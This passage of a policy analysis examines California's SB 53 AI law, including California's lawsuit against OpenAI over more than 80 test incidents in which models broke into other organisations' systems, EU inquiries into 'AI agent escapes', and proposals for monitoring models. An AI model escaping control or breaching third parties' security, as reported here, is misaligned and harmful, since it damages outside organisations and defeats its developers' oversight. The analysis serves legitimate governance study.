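California sued OpenAI on November 16. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. The claims rest on the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, so the state didn't need a frontier AI law such as SB 53 to sue. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business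 practices.

California is asking for a small penalty, $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct and is seeking an order that would change how the company tests its models. Either could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

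The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been since July. Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson describing "an extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

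Alabama has no law like SB 53, but its attorney general also took action, subpoenaing OpenAI in August after a group of states had written to the company demanding transparency (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The advocacy groups also used unfair competition law. They couldn't have sued under SB 53 because only California's attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties.

So far, officials have got more out of OpenAI with their existing investigative powers than SB 53 has publicly produced. The confidential part of SB 53 may have worked better, because companies have to give the state government summaries of the risks from their internal models, and those could have prompted questions that have not been made public.

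### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted mandatory monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

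One explanation is that OpenAI learned from what had just gone wrong, which its proposal closely matches. It had already accepted some of the burden. It said its own new controls had needed "substantial engineering work" and had delayed research. That gives it a good reason to want its rivals to adopt the same controls, and the public benefits if they do. This is again the collective action problem between developers, and OpenAI is asking the state to solve it.

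Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, offered a less flattering explanation for OpenAI's request in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because newer companies may not be able to afford the staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI had made the same argument to Governor Newsom a year earlier, when it was resisting state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura thinks the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

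The change would affect few start-ups if it applied only to companies that SB 53 already treats as large. Kimura's objection would be much stronger if California later extended the change to smaller companies.

The wording of the request that Engadget quotes covers monitoring and securing models, but doesn't mention telling the public what the monitoring finds. A company can sincerely want stricter safety rules and still prefer to keep its incidents private. Less than three months after the request, Bonta complained that OpenAI had withheld details of its incidents.

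### The European inquiries

The European Commission can investigate AI companies even when no event has met a legal definition of an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their models' risks, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

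The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It had asked how many incidents there had been, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

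The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The exemption seems less likely to cover a model already on the market, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident as unreleased. If the exemption does cover the tests, EU law has a gap much like California's during testing, when developers may be running models without their usual safeguards.

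European fines are large enough to matter, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could pay $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission hasn't fined any company yet, and it may hesitate to do so because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The public has learned little from the Commission's inquiries so far, because the answers go to the Commission rather than the public.

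### Fuller frameworks with vaguer thresholds

Companies published more around the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's separate compliance framework dates from December 2025, and OpenAI's from May 2026. The successive frameworks Zhu compared include six revisions from before 2026 and six from after the law began to apply, so Zhu's counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
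|---|---|---|
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Share of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
| Share of material changes that companies didn't clearly announce (excluding xAI, which published no accounts) | 60% | 67% |

Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. The other five revisions added 64 in total, still somewhat more per revision than in the earlier period. But the companies that revised their frameworks weren't the same in each period, and they might have added commitments without any law as their models grew more capable.

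After SB 53 began requiring companies to justify material changes, they were no better at telling readers what had changed. Zhu explains that a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying which commitments changed, and proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy would meet this requirement with almost no effort.

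New commitments are less useful if nobody can tell when they apply. Bengio and colleagues note that AI frameworks typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some frameworks have also become less exact. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version refers only to "historical rates" and drops the example of a doubling, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

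Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold of 2 wouldn't have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it. But METR would have known what to measure. If the threshold is a word like "substantially", the company can accept the measurement and still deny that the change is substantial.

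### The incentive to promise less

A law that binds companies to what they publish gives them a reason to publish less demanding promises. In a simple model, a developer makes a promise if the goodwill it earns is worth more than the expected cost of breaking it. If *b* is the value of the goodwill, *q* the chance that the developer will fail to keep the promise, and *L* the loss if it fails, the developer promises when

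*b* > *qL*, or *q* < *b*/*L*.

Suppose making a promise earns a developer goodwill worth $300,000. Before the law, breaking the promise costs it $1 million in embarrassment, so it makes any promise it has less than a 30% chance of breaking. The law adds a $1 million fine and $3 million in legal costs, which raises the total loss to $5 million. The developer now makes only promises it has less than a 6% chance of breaking.

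The law has removed the promises companies were least likely to keep. Readers lose some ambitious commitments but can rely more on the rest. The loss is more serious when a promise would have made the company try harder, as a public deadline sometimes does.

Critics say this happened at Anthropic. Calvin has described its compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei has defended both the framework and changes to the main policy, and Mowshowitz summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. A company can reasonably want flexibility when its models change every few months. But arguing for it also concedes part of the criticism, since a company that is comfortable being held to its original policy has less need for a separate document.

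Not all of Anthropic's documents fit the criticism. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its main policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework. This may have made them easier to enforce, but in its account of the revision, Anthropic didn't say where they had gone. Changes to the compliance framework itself are harder to check, because its changelog describes four versions but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the portal where it publishes the document.

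OpenAI seems to have done the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its legal framework includes a category for loss of control that the Midas Project says its voluntary one lacks. OpenAI was then accused of breaking the law by not publishing the results. Other companies will have noticed. They will learn that promises aren't really binding if the state takes no action, or to leave such categories out if it fines OpenAI.

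The share of changes that weakened existing commitments was slightly lower in 2026 than before, so the figures don't show a general retreat. But companies could see the laws coming and may have loosened their frameworks early, and a dozen revisions are too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. A minimum standard, such as the one Newsom's experts recommended in November, would keep companies' commitments from falling below a set level.

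### How to tell whether SB 53 is working

No systematic study of compliance with SB 53 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Zhu measures how companies announce changes to their promises, not whether they keep them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the text of the law and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intent", without verified compliance. Bengio and colleagues write that outside checks of companies' frameworks are rare partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard external audits.

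Researchers could borrow Jin and Leslie's approach of comparing places with and without a rule. SB 53 covers all the large developers, which leaves few good comparison companies, but it requires release reports only for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They could compare system cards for models above and below that threshold at the same companies. If cards for the larger models went from covering 60% of a list of safety topics in 2025 to 80% in 2026, while those for smaller models went from 50% to 65%, the law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 5 percentage points.

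That estimate would be too low if companies wrote every card to the legal standard for convenience. Outsiders also rarely know whether the law covers a particular model, though the state could ask. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should report about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use only internally. The list would make a good checklist for the summaries that SB 53 requires, but only California's officials can apply it because the summaries are confidential.

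Better system cards, like higher hygiene scores, wouldn't prove that anyone was safer. Incident counts wouldn't prove it on their own either, because a company that starts monitoring its models properly will find more incidents. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 would be a worse sign if the company had been monitoring carefully all along than if it had only just started. Companies would therefore need to publish, alongside any count, how much activity they monitored and what share of planted test incidents their monitors caught.
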